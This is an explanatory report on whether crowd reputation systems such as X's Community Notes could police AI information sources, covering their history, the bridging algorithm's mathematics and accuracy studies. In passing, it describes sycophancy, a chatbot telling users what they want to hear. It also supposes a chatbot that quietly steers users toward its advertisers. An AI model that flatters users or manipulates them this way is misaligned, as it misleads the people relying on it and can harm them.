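# Can decentralized reputation mechanisms police the reliability of AI information sources?

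## What is a decentralized reputation mechanism, and what must it do to police an AI source?

In a decentralized reputation mechanism, many independent people judge a source or its statements, and a published rule combines their judgements. Buyers on an online market use one when they rate sellers, as do the volunteers who write and rate short corrections to misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). These mechanisms began with human sellers and posters, and whether they can also police AI information sources is a newer question. An AI information source is any AI system that people rely on for claims about the world, such as a chatbot, a search summary, a fact-checking bot, or an agent that looks things up and acts on what it finds.

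Policing AI sources matters because many people now take advice from them and few others see that advice. OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users, who consult it on decisions about jobs, renovations and business software. No editor reads an answer before the user does, and in most cases nobody else reads it afterwards. Developers test their models before release, but only on questions that someone thought to include. Together, users run into far more of a model's failures than any tester will. A mechanism that gathered what users notice might catch a bad source that had passed the tests.

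### Terms

Source reputation means what people believe about a source's reliability, given its record. It helps them judge the source's next claim. A reader who knows that an account has posted faked footage four times need not investigate the fifth video from scratch. In *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals for technology that helps people work out what to trust, Forethought argued for tracking reliability topic by topic, because a single general reputation mixes many dimensions and is easier to game. This applies to AI too, since a model that is dependable on tax law may be poor on drug interactions.

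An annotation adds context beside a statement without changing or removing it. A correction is an annotation that contradicts the statement and gives the right information. A rating is a judgement on a scale, which may have only two points, such as "helpful" and "not helpful". People on eBay rate the seller, but on X they rate the proposed correction, and nobody rates the account that posted the falsehood. A platform could therefore correct falsehoods well for years without giving any of its users a reputation.

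An unreliable source is often wrong, whereas a manipulative source steers people by means they would reject if they saw them, and it can do this without saying anything false. OpenAI states that the advertisements in ChatGPT do not influence its answers, but suppose another company's chatbot did favour its advertisers. Each recommendation might be accurate and each product decent. Volunteers who check claims one at a time would then find nothing to correct, because the bias would be visible only to someone who compared thousands of conversations.

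### From eBay to Community Notes

The auction site eBay began asking buyers and sellers to rate each other in 1996 and displayed the running total beside each name, so strangers could trade with some idea of whom they were dealing with. Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, instead let any reader rewrite a statement and did not give writers a score.

Twitter's staff had Wikipedia in mind when they began work on a crowd system at the end of 2019. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall three complaints about the in-house moderators and professional fact-checkers that platforms then relied on. They took days to check a claim, there were too few of them, and many users did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Wikipedia had solved the problems of speed and scale, but the team thought it still had problems with trust and bias.

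The pilot, Birdwatch, opened in January 2021 with 500 participants. At first, notes appeared on a separate website, carried their writers' names, and counted as valid if 84% of ratings called them helpful. Participants soon told the team that they did not want their names attached to a correction of someone like the President, so the team made notes anonymous. It also replaced the 84% rule with a bridging algorithm, which publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Twitter opened the system to readers across the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world in December. It renamed the programme Community Notes between those two expansions, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

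In this programme, a note is a short correction or piece of context that someone proposes for a post, and a rater is a volunteer who judges whether the note is helpful. A published note has reached the status "Currently Rated Helpful", and everyone sees it under the post. An unresolved note remains at "Needs More Ratings", and the public does not see it. The publication rate is the share of proposed notes that are published. Since late 2025, X has also admitted AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes for human raters to judge.

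Other platforms followed with their own bridging systems. YouTube announced a trial of notes on videos in June 2024 (Reuters, *YouTube tests context 'notes' feature for videos*, 2024). Meta announced its version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, and has since ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, according to Meta's *Community Notes* rules page. TikTok calls its version Footnotes. Nearly 80,000 Americans had qualified to contribute when it opened in July 2025, according to *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US* (Presser, 2025).

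Meta says its programme has more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). In September 2026 Meta began trials in sixteen Latin American countries, where volunteers can sign up but the public will not see notes until the company judges that the system works.

### What the crowd decides and what the platform keeps

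These systems are only partly decentralized. Volunteers write and rate the notes, but the platform owns the scoring rule, the data, and the space under the post where a note appears.

X has gone furthest in limiting its own control over notes. According to Baxter and colleagues, the company has no button for promoting or demoting a note and has never changed the status of an individual one. It would act against a single note only if the note broke the platform's rules. Otherwise, it either runs the whole system or takes it down. X also publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring and compare the result with the site. Outsiders have contributed some of the code, but X decides which changes to accept and could replace the scoring rule at any time.

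Other platforms keep more control. Meta excludes advertisements from the programme, removes notes that break its content standards, and is still working out how to share information about the system's performance. TikTok uses automated and human moderators to take down footnotes that violate its guidelines. YouTube announced in *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* that the paid evaluators who already assessed its search results would rate the notes in its first pilot, and promised to bring contributors into the rating later.

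For AI sources, this division of power creates a conflict of interest. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, both build AI models. Such a company may control the rule by which volunteers judge its own product. Meta does allow notes on posts by Meta and its executives.

### Seven conditions

A mechanism can count a failure against a source only if all of the following hold.

1. Visibility: people other than the one who received the claim can see it.
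2. Recognition: one of them realises that it is false or manipulative.
3. Attribution: they can tie the failure to an identity that lasts.
4. Combination: a rule turns many judgements into one verdict, and no faction or owner of fake accounts can capture it.
5. Timing: the verdict comes before most of the harm.
6. Reach: the verdict gets to the people who rely on the source.
7. Cost: the source loses something by it, such as custom, audience or money.

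Small losses at each step compound quickly. If each of the seven conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all seven would hold together about 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). This figure is only an illustration, because real conditions are not independent. For example, a claim that many people see is also one that somebody is likely to recognise as false. A mechanism can also miss some failures and still police a source, as long as it catches enough of them to reveal a pattern.

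Two hypothetical falsehoods illustrate the conditions. In the first, an account on X posts a two-year-old video of a bombing and says the bombing happened that morning. In the second, a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot tells her that the two are safe together, but the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

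Everyone who scrolls past the video on X sees the same video, so any volunteer there could check it, but only the person who asked about ibuprofen sees the chatbot's answer. OpenAI describes its users' conversations as private, and few people would want strangers reading their medical questions. Existing programmes also leave out private content. Meta's rules, for example, exclude messages and any post with a limited audience. Some AI sources are more public than a chatbot. When a bot replies in a public thread, everyone in the thread can see its mistakes, and a search summary appears to anyone who types the same query, though perhaps not in the same words each time.

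Seeing a false claim helps little unless someone who sees it can tell that it is wrong. Among the thousands who watch the video, someone may remember the original footage or find it with an image search. Baxter and colleagues report that even people who disagree on most things can often agree on a note about old footage. The woman, however, asked about ibuprofen because she did not know the answer. A pharmacist would have caught the mistake at once, but none was in the conversation, and if she bleeds she may well blame the warfarin. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes mistakes even harder to recognize. Someone who hoped to hear that the tablets were fine has less reason to doubt the answer and may even rate it highly.

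It is also harder to assign blame for a chatbot's mistake than for the video. The video belongs to an account with a name and a history that a suspicious reader can scroll through, although the reader has to count the notes under its posts because X shows no total beside the account's name. A chatbot can keep its name when the model behind it changes. In July 2026 alone, OpenAI released three versions of its model GPT-5.6, at very different prices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A complaint about "ChatGPT" could concern any of several models, and the one that made the mistake may be out of service by the time anybody investigates. The same model might also answer the same question correctly on a second try.

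X's bridging algorithm combines the ratings of the note about the video, and a determined opponent will try to corrupt those ratings. In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many fake accounts to outweigh independent raters or to imitate them. Platforms use entry requirements to make each fake account harder to set up. Meta, for example, requires an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication.

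The woman who got the ibuprofen answer can press a thumbs-down button, but that informs only the company, so there are no public reports to combine. Suppose the chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 10,000 people, and one in a thousand notices and says so in public. Those ten complaints would look like bad luck if they were scattered across ten people's social media feeds, but on a single record they would warn the next patient.

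The two cases differ most in timing. A note on the video can arrive hours late and still help everyone who has yet to see the post. But the woman takes the tablets that evening, before any crowd could gather and agree on a verdict on her answer, even if it could see the answer. Only a verdict that existed before she asked could help her, and it would have to be a verdict on the source, based on its answers to other people's questions. So while correcting statements one by one can work for public posts, private answers need something closer to eBay's running total.

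A verdict also has to reach the people who see the claim. The note is attached to the video, and X notifies people who engaged with the post before the note appeared. But Mündges points out that users in other countries do not see notes by Meta's American contributors, even when they see the false post. The chatbot has no equivalent place for a warning unless the company provides one inside the conversation. The woman might post a screenshot on X, where her followers would see it, but other patients on warfarin who typed the same question into their own private chats would not.

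Finally, unreliable sources must lose something when they are caught. An eBay seller with bad feedback stands to lose sales. The account that posted the old footage may be embarrassed, which is sometimes enough. According to the Community Notes team, soon after the American launch the White House retracted a post that had received a note. On Meta's platforms, a published note brings no penalty and does not reduce a post's reach, whereas a "false" verdict under the American fact-checking programme did cut a post's distribution. The chatbot's maker stands to lose one user out of a billion, and only if she finds out that the answer was wrong.

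## How do volunteers' ratings become a published correction?

Suppose a volunteer on X recognises the two-year-old bombing video and proposes a note that links to the original footage. Other volunteers rate the note, and an algorithm turns their ratings into a score that determines whether the public sees the note. According to *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), Meta started from the same open-source algorithm, so the algorithm's strengths and faults now matter beyond X.

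### From proposal to display

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers can join the programme only if they have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. Newcomers can only rate notes. Their rating score rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't, and they can write notes once it reaches 5. The delay discourages people who want to join and post one angry note the same day. The scoring also rewards raters for guessing what everyone else will decide. Writers can lose the right to write notes if other people keep rejecting theirs. Other users can request a note on a post, and if enough do, X alerts the writers with the best records.

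Raters mark a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which the algorithm stores as 1, 0.5 or 0. Every note starts as "Needs More Ratings" and stays there unless its score is high enough for "Currently Rated Helpful" or low enough for "Currently Rated Not Helpful". The threshold for "Currently Rated Not Helpful" was −0.08 when Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) first described the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives it as −0.05.

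X now refits the whole model every hour (Laprevotte 2026, *Needs More Ratings*). When a note first passes, X holds it in a preview state for 30 to 60 minutes before the public sees it. Ratings keep arriving after that, so a published note can disappear. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached "Helpful" about three hours after a volunteer proposed it. A day later it was back at "Needs More Ratings", after the account behind the story had asked its Telegram subscribers to vote it down. X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created.

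### The scoring model

Birdwatch's original 84% rule took no account of who was rating. A note that delighted one faction could pass if the other faction stayed away. The bridging algorithm instead tries to predict every rating from what it has learned about the rater and the note:

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- r̂_un is the predicted rating of note n by rater u.
- μ is a constant for the whole system, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
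- i_u is the rater's leniency. Some people approve of almost everything.
- f_u is the rater's position on a line that runs from one viewpoint to the opposite one, with zero in the middle.
- f_n is the note's position on the same line. The product f_u·f_n is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the appeal that the note has left once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

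Engineers call this technique matrix factorization and use it widely to recommend films and products. A film site would use f_u·f_n to recommend films that match each viewer's taste. X estimates that term so it can set it aside, and judges the note mainly on i_n.

The algorithm looks for the values that make the following total as small as possible, where r_un is the actual rating:

Σ(r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σi_u² + Σi_n²) + 0.03 × (Σf_u² + Σf_n²)

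The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two are penalties that pull every value towards zero unless the ratings justify something larger. This method, called regularised least squares, prevents a few ratings from having too much influence on the values for a rater or note. The model also treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes. The penalty on scores is five times the penalty on positions, so the algorithm explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can and attributes only the remainder to the note itself.

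The algorithm places raters along a line using only their ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right. People who judge the same notes alike end up close together. Which end of the line gets positive numbers is arbitrary, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, so the signs do not stand for named parties. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it captures the main polarising divide.

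Twitter compared the new algorithm with the 84% rule in a survey of its users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Wojcik and colleagues had used that same survey to pick the winning algorithm, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was 26%, although the notes in it only had to meet a lower standard than the one for publication.

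### A worked example with two camps

The table shows how the algorithm would score three sets of ratings from eight hypothetical raters, ignoring for now the effect of having so few ratings. Four raters belong to camp A, with f_u = +1, and four to camp B, with f_u = −1. All have the same baseline, μ + i_u = 0.2.

| Note | Camp A | Camp B | Average rating | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This footage is two years old", with a link | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
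| "This account spreads propaganda" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| The propaganda note, before camp B has seen it | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Both camps like the footage note. If its position, f_n, were on either side of zero, the algorithm would predict that one camp dislikes it. So f_n stays at zero, and i_n accounts for all the support above the baseline.

Viewpoint explains the camps' split over the propaganda note. With f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.3, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which matches how they rated it.

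Before camp B rates the propaganda note, its support is unanimous, and an 84% rule would publish it once it had enough ratings. Any f_n and i_n that add up to 0.8 would fit camp A's four ratings equally well, so the penalties determine the split. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on an equally large f_n, so the total penalty is smallest when f_n takes five sixths of the 0.8. That leaves i_n, the note's score, at only 0.13.

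The core model publishes a note only if its i_n is at least 0.40 and its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the propaganda note meets neither condition. X also requires helpful ratings to outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin, and some filters use the reasons that raters tick on the form. The algorithm also screens the raters. In the 2022 version, it scored all the notes provisionally, then discarded people who had written too many poor notes and raters whose ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. For this comparison, it counted only ratings made before other people's ratings became public, so that nobody could earn a good record by copying. This screening removed about half of the raters and ratings, and the algorithm then scored the notes again without them.

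Agreement counts as bridging only if it spans this one line, but people who vote the same way can still disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and added a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. The second line improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least over institutions and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the divisive notes may simply be worse. Goyal and colleagues are warier of extra lines, because a typical rater judges fewer than 1% of all notes, and a second position estimated from so little data may be mostly noise.

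### The hidden demand for volume

The footage note would not go public yet, even though all eight raters approved of it. To see why, subtract from each rating everything that the model explains without i_n. What remains is the residual, r_un − μ − i_u − f_u·f_n, and for the footage note it is 0.8 every time. The best-fitting score is an average of these residuals, shrunk towards zero:

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

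Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their mean residual. The 8.97 comes from the penalty on scores, which under X's current scaling is 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. The penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that judge the note no better than average. With eight real ratings, the footage note scores 0.8 × 8 / 16.97 = 0.38, just below the threshold.

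Setting i_n to 0.40 and solving for k gives the number of ratings a note needs:

k ≥ 3.588 / (r̄ − 0.40)

A note with a mean residual of 0.8 needs 9 ratings to reach the threshold. At 0.6 it needs 18, at 0.5 it needs 36, and at 0.4 or below no number is enough. Passing therefore depends on the number of ratings as well as the note's quality, and good but unspectacular notes take the longest to pass.

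Many unresolved notes never get the ratings they need to be published. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes with the status "Needs More Ratings" that passed every check except the score in a reconstruction of the core model. About a third (178,783) had a mean residual high enough that more ratings of the same kind would have got them published. Among those old enough to have a complete history, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third.

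The need for nine ratings is a serious obstacle to policing AI sources in the same way. A popular video can attract that many raters in minutes, but a private answer like the one the warfarin patient got could never reach nine on its own.

Oddly, the formula also allows a favourable rating to make a note fail. Suppose a ninth rater like the others lifts the footage note's score to 0.401, and it passes. A tenth rater, who likes nearly everything and has a baseline of 0.7, also rates the note "Helpful", but the residual is only 0.3. The total of the residuals rises from 7.2 to 7.5, the divisor rises from 17.97 to 18.97, and the score drops to 0.395. Near the threshold, any supporting rating with a residual below 0.40 lowers the score.

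Support from the note's own side can lower its score in another way. Each rating can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the rater's position on the horizontal axis and the rating minus the rater's baseline on the vertical axis. The algorithm fits a line to these points, with slope f_n and height i_n at the neutral midpoint. If most of the points are on the right, an enthusiastic rating from a rater at the far right can raise the line at that end and lower it in the middle. The algorithm then treats the note as more partisan and lowers its score.

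### Why the bar is high

Wojcik and colleagues wrote that Twitter's team chose a strict rule because it cared more about keeping bad notes out than about publishing every good one. They thought a published bad note would hurt both the community and the company's reputation. Baxter and colleagues have since argued that even a correct note can do damage if many readers find it unfair, because those readers may trust the next one less. Waiting for more ratings also protects against chance and against a handful of friends who vote together.

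Waiting for extra ratings delays a note, because each rating has to come from somebody who sees the post. Meanwhile the post keeps spreading, often for many hours. De la Fuente and colleagues describe the same conflict between safeguards and speed. They suspect that trust in the programme would fall if X published notes more freely, but they did not test this.

X does, however, collect some evidence on quality. It occasionally shows contributors a randomly chosen note and marks the resulting ratings in its public data. Contributors who find a note themselves may have come to it because its subject annoyed them, so the ratings of randomly shown notes are a fairer sample of opinion. Of the clear verdicts these raters gave on notes that X published, 90.8% were "Helpful". When Laprevotte lowered the threshold in the reconstructed core model from 0.40 to 0.31, the model would have published 37,401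 notes that X had not, and 83.8% of the clear verdicts on those were "Helpful". A lower threshold would therefore let through many notes that are somewhat worse on average, though most of these raters would still call them helpful.

### Attempts to publish sooner

AI note writers have made the shortage of ratings more pressing, because they can propose notes much faster than people can judge them. X responded with the Gaussian scorer, a second model that entered production on 10 November 2025. It runs after the core model has scored the notes and can publish some that have fewer ratings. It has its own threshold but still places raters on a single line, like the additional models X runs for particular topics and groups.

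Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past judgements followed the quality of notes and not just their politics. X's core model adjusts for raters' viewpoint and leniency, but then counts a careless rater's opinion as much as a careful one's. On heavily rated notes from before the 2024 American election, the proposed version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's model. Accuracy here means consistency with the wider body of ratings, because no outside standard of truth exists for these notes.

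Laprevotte proposes replacing the score with precedent. Under this rule, X should publish a note if it has already published notes with weaker evidence, even on other subjects. The evidence for a note is described by four measurements from each camp: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. One note counts as better supported than another only if it does at least as well on all eight measurements.

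To qualify, a note must beat at least five notes that X published, and no note that X rejected can beat it. It also needs a minimum amount of support, equivalent to about eight typical ratings, and must still qualify after the rule adds one imaginary, maximally hostile rating to either camp's ratings. Because the rule adds up support instead of averaging it, an extra favourable rating can never disqualify a note.

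Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying X's public records in order. He used notes from before 10 November 2025 as precedents and applied the rule to the 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between then and the end of August 2026. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, while X published 91,670. The last column of the table gives the share of "Helpful" verdicts from the randomly selected raters.

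| Who published the note | Notes | "Helpful" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
| Precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The rule thus recovered 75.4% of the notes X had published and added 35,945 others, equal to 39% of X's total. The added notes had nearly as many ratings as those X published, with a median of 50 compared with 57, and X eventually marked only 31 of them "Not Helpful".

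The rule improves speed less than it improves coverage. On notes that both the rule and X published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier, even after Laprevotte added X's processing delay and preview period to its times. The mean lead was 9.3 hours because X publishes some notes very late, and the rule published many of those earlier. An hour could matter a good deal for the bombing video, but the system would still be slow.

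The added notes are also not quite as good as the table suggests. They match the notes that only X published, but those are the most disputed part of its output. Compared with all the notes X published, they fall five percentage points short. About a third of the notes that the rule added early no longer qualified on the evidence available when their status locked, and raters liked those least. If the rule waited for the lock, it would add 22,351 notes as good as X's own, but most people would have seen the posts by then. X could instead publish early and keep checking, as it does now.

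A simpler change, lowering the scoring threshold, might work as well. Laprevotte tried this in a reconstruction of the Gaussian scorer, loosening it until it added about as many notes as the precedent rule did at the lock. The notes that only the loosened scorer added did 2.1 percentage points better with the random raters. The precedent rule would also make it harder for a coordinated group to suppress a note but easier to promote one. A replay of old records cannot show how people would have rated the extra notes once the public could see them.

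## Are the crowd's verdicts accurate?

The bridging algorithm measures agreement and does not check facts. The random raters' verdicts that Laprevotte used to grade notes were also opinions. Raters can agree on something false. If both camps believed that antibiotics cure colds, they would vote down a correct note that said otherwise. A correct note can also fail because raters disagree, for example when half of them distrust the health agency it cites.

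To measure how often raters are right when they agree, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the ratings. Most have used the judgements of professional fact-checkers or doctors.

### Small crowds against professionals

The best-known comparison is *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook gave the researchers articles that its software had selected because they were widely shared, looked likely to be false, or dealt with civic or health topics. Three freelance fact-checkers researched 207 of these, spending up to half an hour on each. In February 2020, 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each rated 20 of the articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. Each rating took about 36 seconds. The researchers then averaged the ratings of politically balanced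 groups.

The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They gave the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) to only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average score from 22 laypeople who also saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small, balanced crowd can match professionals.

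This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them and so easier to correlate with. If the three were equally reliable and made independent errors, a fourth fact-checker of the same quality would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average (0.62 / √(0.62 + 0.38/3)), somewhat above the crowd's 0.66. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) similarly interprets the result as showing that the headline-only crowd came close to a single journalist but did not match one.

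The same paper reports an experiment in which laypeople did more work. Panels that read the whole article could outperform one journalist, panels that looked at links to evidence could outperform two, and panels that searched for evidence themselves could outperform three. Performance means agreement with another journalist's ratings.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, ran a harder test and got a worse result. Every day for 39 days, they picked the most popular new articles from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-aligned outlets known for publishing false stories. About 90 ordinary Americans and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. The study covered 135 articles and collected 12,883 lay evaluations.

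The study treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as the truth. *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), the team's account of the work, reports that a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time, while crowds using their own most common answer stayed below 63%. Crowds made up only of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. Machine learning raised the best crowds to 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that comparison.

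The team suggested three reasons for the gap between the two studies. Their articles all came from poor sources, their raters read the full text, and their stories were new, whereas many of Allen's were months or years old. Reading the full text probably did not cause the gap, since it seems to have helped the panels in the *Searching For* experiment. The age of the stories matters more for policing a source, because a correction does the most good in the first hours, when there may be no published fact-check.

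### What the vaccine study covered

Both experiments paid people to judge assigned articles, whereas volunteers on X choose what to annotate and rate, so their notes need separate testing. A team at the University of California San Diego tested them in a study for the medical journal *JAMA*. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 657 of 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023 concerned COVID-19 vaccination. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, reviewers including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist assessed a random sample of 205. They judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate.

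Contributors proposed far more than 45,783 notes in that year, so the pool probably consisted of published ones. If so, the 97.5% measures how often the vaccine notes that the algorithm passed were right, but not how many correct notes it didn't pass. Most notes never get a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that X had published 9.4% of the notes written between January 2024 and June 2026 and left 87.1% unresolved.

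The subject also made it easier for the notes to be accurate. About half of them dealt with alleged side effects and 37% with conspiracy theories, and by 2023 health agencies, journals and newspapers had published a great deal on both. Nimit Desai, a co-author of the study, said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation". There is less evidence on other subjects, but it also supports the notes' accuracy. Saeed et al. (2022) compared early Birdwatch notes with professional fact-checks and found significantly more agreement than disagreement.

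Even if published notes are mostly right, readers can't infer that a post without one is accurate, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Contributors can write such notes and other raters can see them, but they cannot earn "Helpful" status. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% carried a displayed note. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the study, none of which were shown to the public.

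Fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok judged accurate displayed a note calling them misleading. That suggests false alarms are rare, although Grok also makes mistakes. Published notes have a serious gap as a measure of source reputation. They record some of a source's errors but don't confirm its accurate posts, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

### Harder claims get fewer ratings

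Checking a note takes effort, and volunteers can choose to skip it. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (March 2026), Wack, Warren and Alam tested whether this affects which claims get corrected. They collected 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. They showed the posts, without the notes, to 382 survey participants, who rated how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check.

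Posts that seemed easy to check received a published note 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for posts that seemed both believable and hard to check. Contributors proposed just as many notes for the hard claims, but other volunteers rated those notes less often. The best-supported note on the hardest claims received about 25 fewer ratings than on the easiest. A note with middling support can need 36 ratings to pass, so that shortfall can easily keep a good note off the site.

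Raters mostly skipped the notes on hard claims rather than marking them "Not Helpful" more often. The hard claims were no more likely to be true, at least according to an OpenAI model with web search that the researchers used as a check. The notes on these claims were slightly weaker, with fewer links, but the drop in the number of ratings was the larger effect.

The difficulty scores are rough because each post had only two judges, who barely agreed with each other, though such noise is more likely to hide a relationship than to create one. It is harder to establish that the volunteers were lazy. The rating counts look the same whether people were unwilling or unable to judge, and a volunteer who cannot tell whether a statistic about heart inflammation is wrong may be right to leave it alone. In either case, the crowd corrects fewer of the claims most likely to fool people.

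### Notes that disappear

If a Community Note's status reflected its accuracy, the status would rarely change after publication unless the facts changed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their "Helpful" status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers, while notes on science and the economy were less likely to.

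Displaying a note brings in new raters. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more favourable to the note, while people with opposite records became more hostile. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the hostile group's later ratings, scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed up. They concluded that polarised rating, more than poor quality, makes notes disappear.

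That conclusion is plausible but not proven. Excluding a group's negative ratings would raise almost any note's score, so the rerun shows that those ratings mattered but not that they were wrong. Chuai and colleagues also relied on earlier research for the accuracy of published notes and did not fact-check the ones that disappeared. Their best evidence is that the hostile raters turned against notes citing high-quality websites. Even if some removals were deserved, a note's status on a given day depends partly on who has rated it so far.

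### Where the evidence comes from

Volunteers who write Community Notes seldom investigate a claim from scratch. Most link to the work of someone who already has. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes written up to January 2025. At least 5% of the notes cited a professional fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful.

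Volunteers rely on fact-checkers most for difficult subjects, although those low percentages on their own suggest that most notes could be written without them. In a sample of 8,000 notes, 44% of those that cited a fact-checker dealt with a conspiracy theory or some other broad misleading narrative, compared with 22% of the rest. Notes citing fact-checkers were also more common on health and science. Volunteers use other reporting too. An earlier study that Borenstein and colleagues cite found that 55% of links in notes went to news sites and 18% to research.

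Andreou and Sirivianos report that, in a study by Solovev and Pröllochs, the odds of raters judging a note "Helpful" were 2.33 times as high when the note linked to an outside source.

A crowd may therefore fail when it has no reliable reporting to cite. If a post misstates what a town council decided and no reporter attended the meeting, a volunteer who was in the room can write a correct note, but raters elsewhere cannot confirm it. This may be part of the reason Godel's crowds struggled with day-old stories.

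Because notes depend on professional fact-checking, treating them as a substitute for it is risky. Borenstein and colleagues argue that platforms which stop funding fact-checkers, as Meta has begun to do, will weaken the notes meant to replace them. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) recommends using both notes and professional fact-checkers, because volunteers have no shared training or method and aren't accountable for mistakes.

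### Do explanations make up for errors?

Defenders of notes can reply that a note, unlike a bare label such as "false", gives its reasons and usually a link, so readers don't have to take the crowd's word for it. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, compared notes with bare warnings in an experiment on 1,810 Americans, who each saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts carried a bare warning from experts, a bare warning from the community, a real note from X, or nothing.

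On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average trust was 0.63 for notes, 0.59 for expert warnings and 0.57 for community warnings. Notes also helped people the most in spotting misleading posts. Both Biden and Trump supporters trusted notes more than expert warnings, though the gain was smaller among Trump supporters. When warnings came without an explanation, people trusted the community's slightly less than the experts', so the advantage of notes seems to come from the explanation rather than the crowd.

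The experiment did not test explanations written by experts, which might have done even better. It also used only notes that raters with different viewpoints had already approved, so the results don't show whether readers would notice that a well-written note was wrong. Explanations let doubtful readers follow the link and check, which limits the harm from a bad note, but they don't help with posts that never get a note.

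### Which AI errors could a lay crowd judge?

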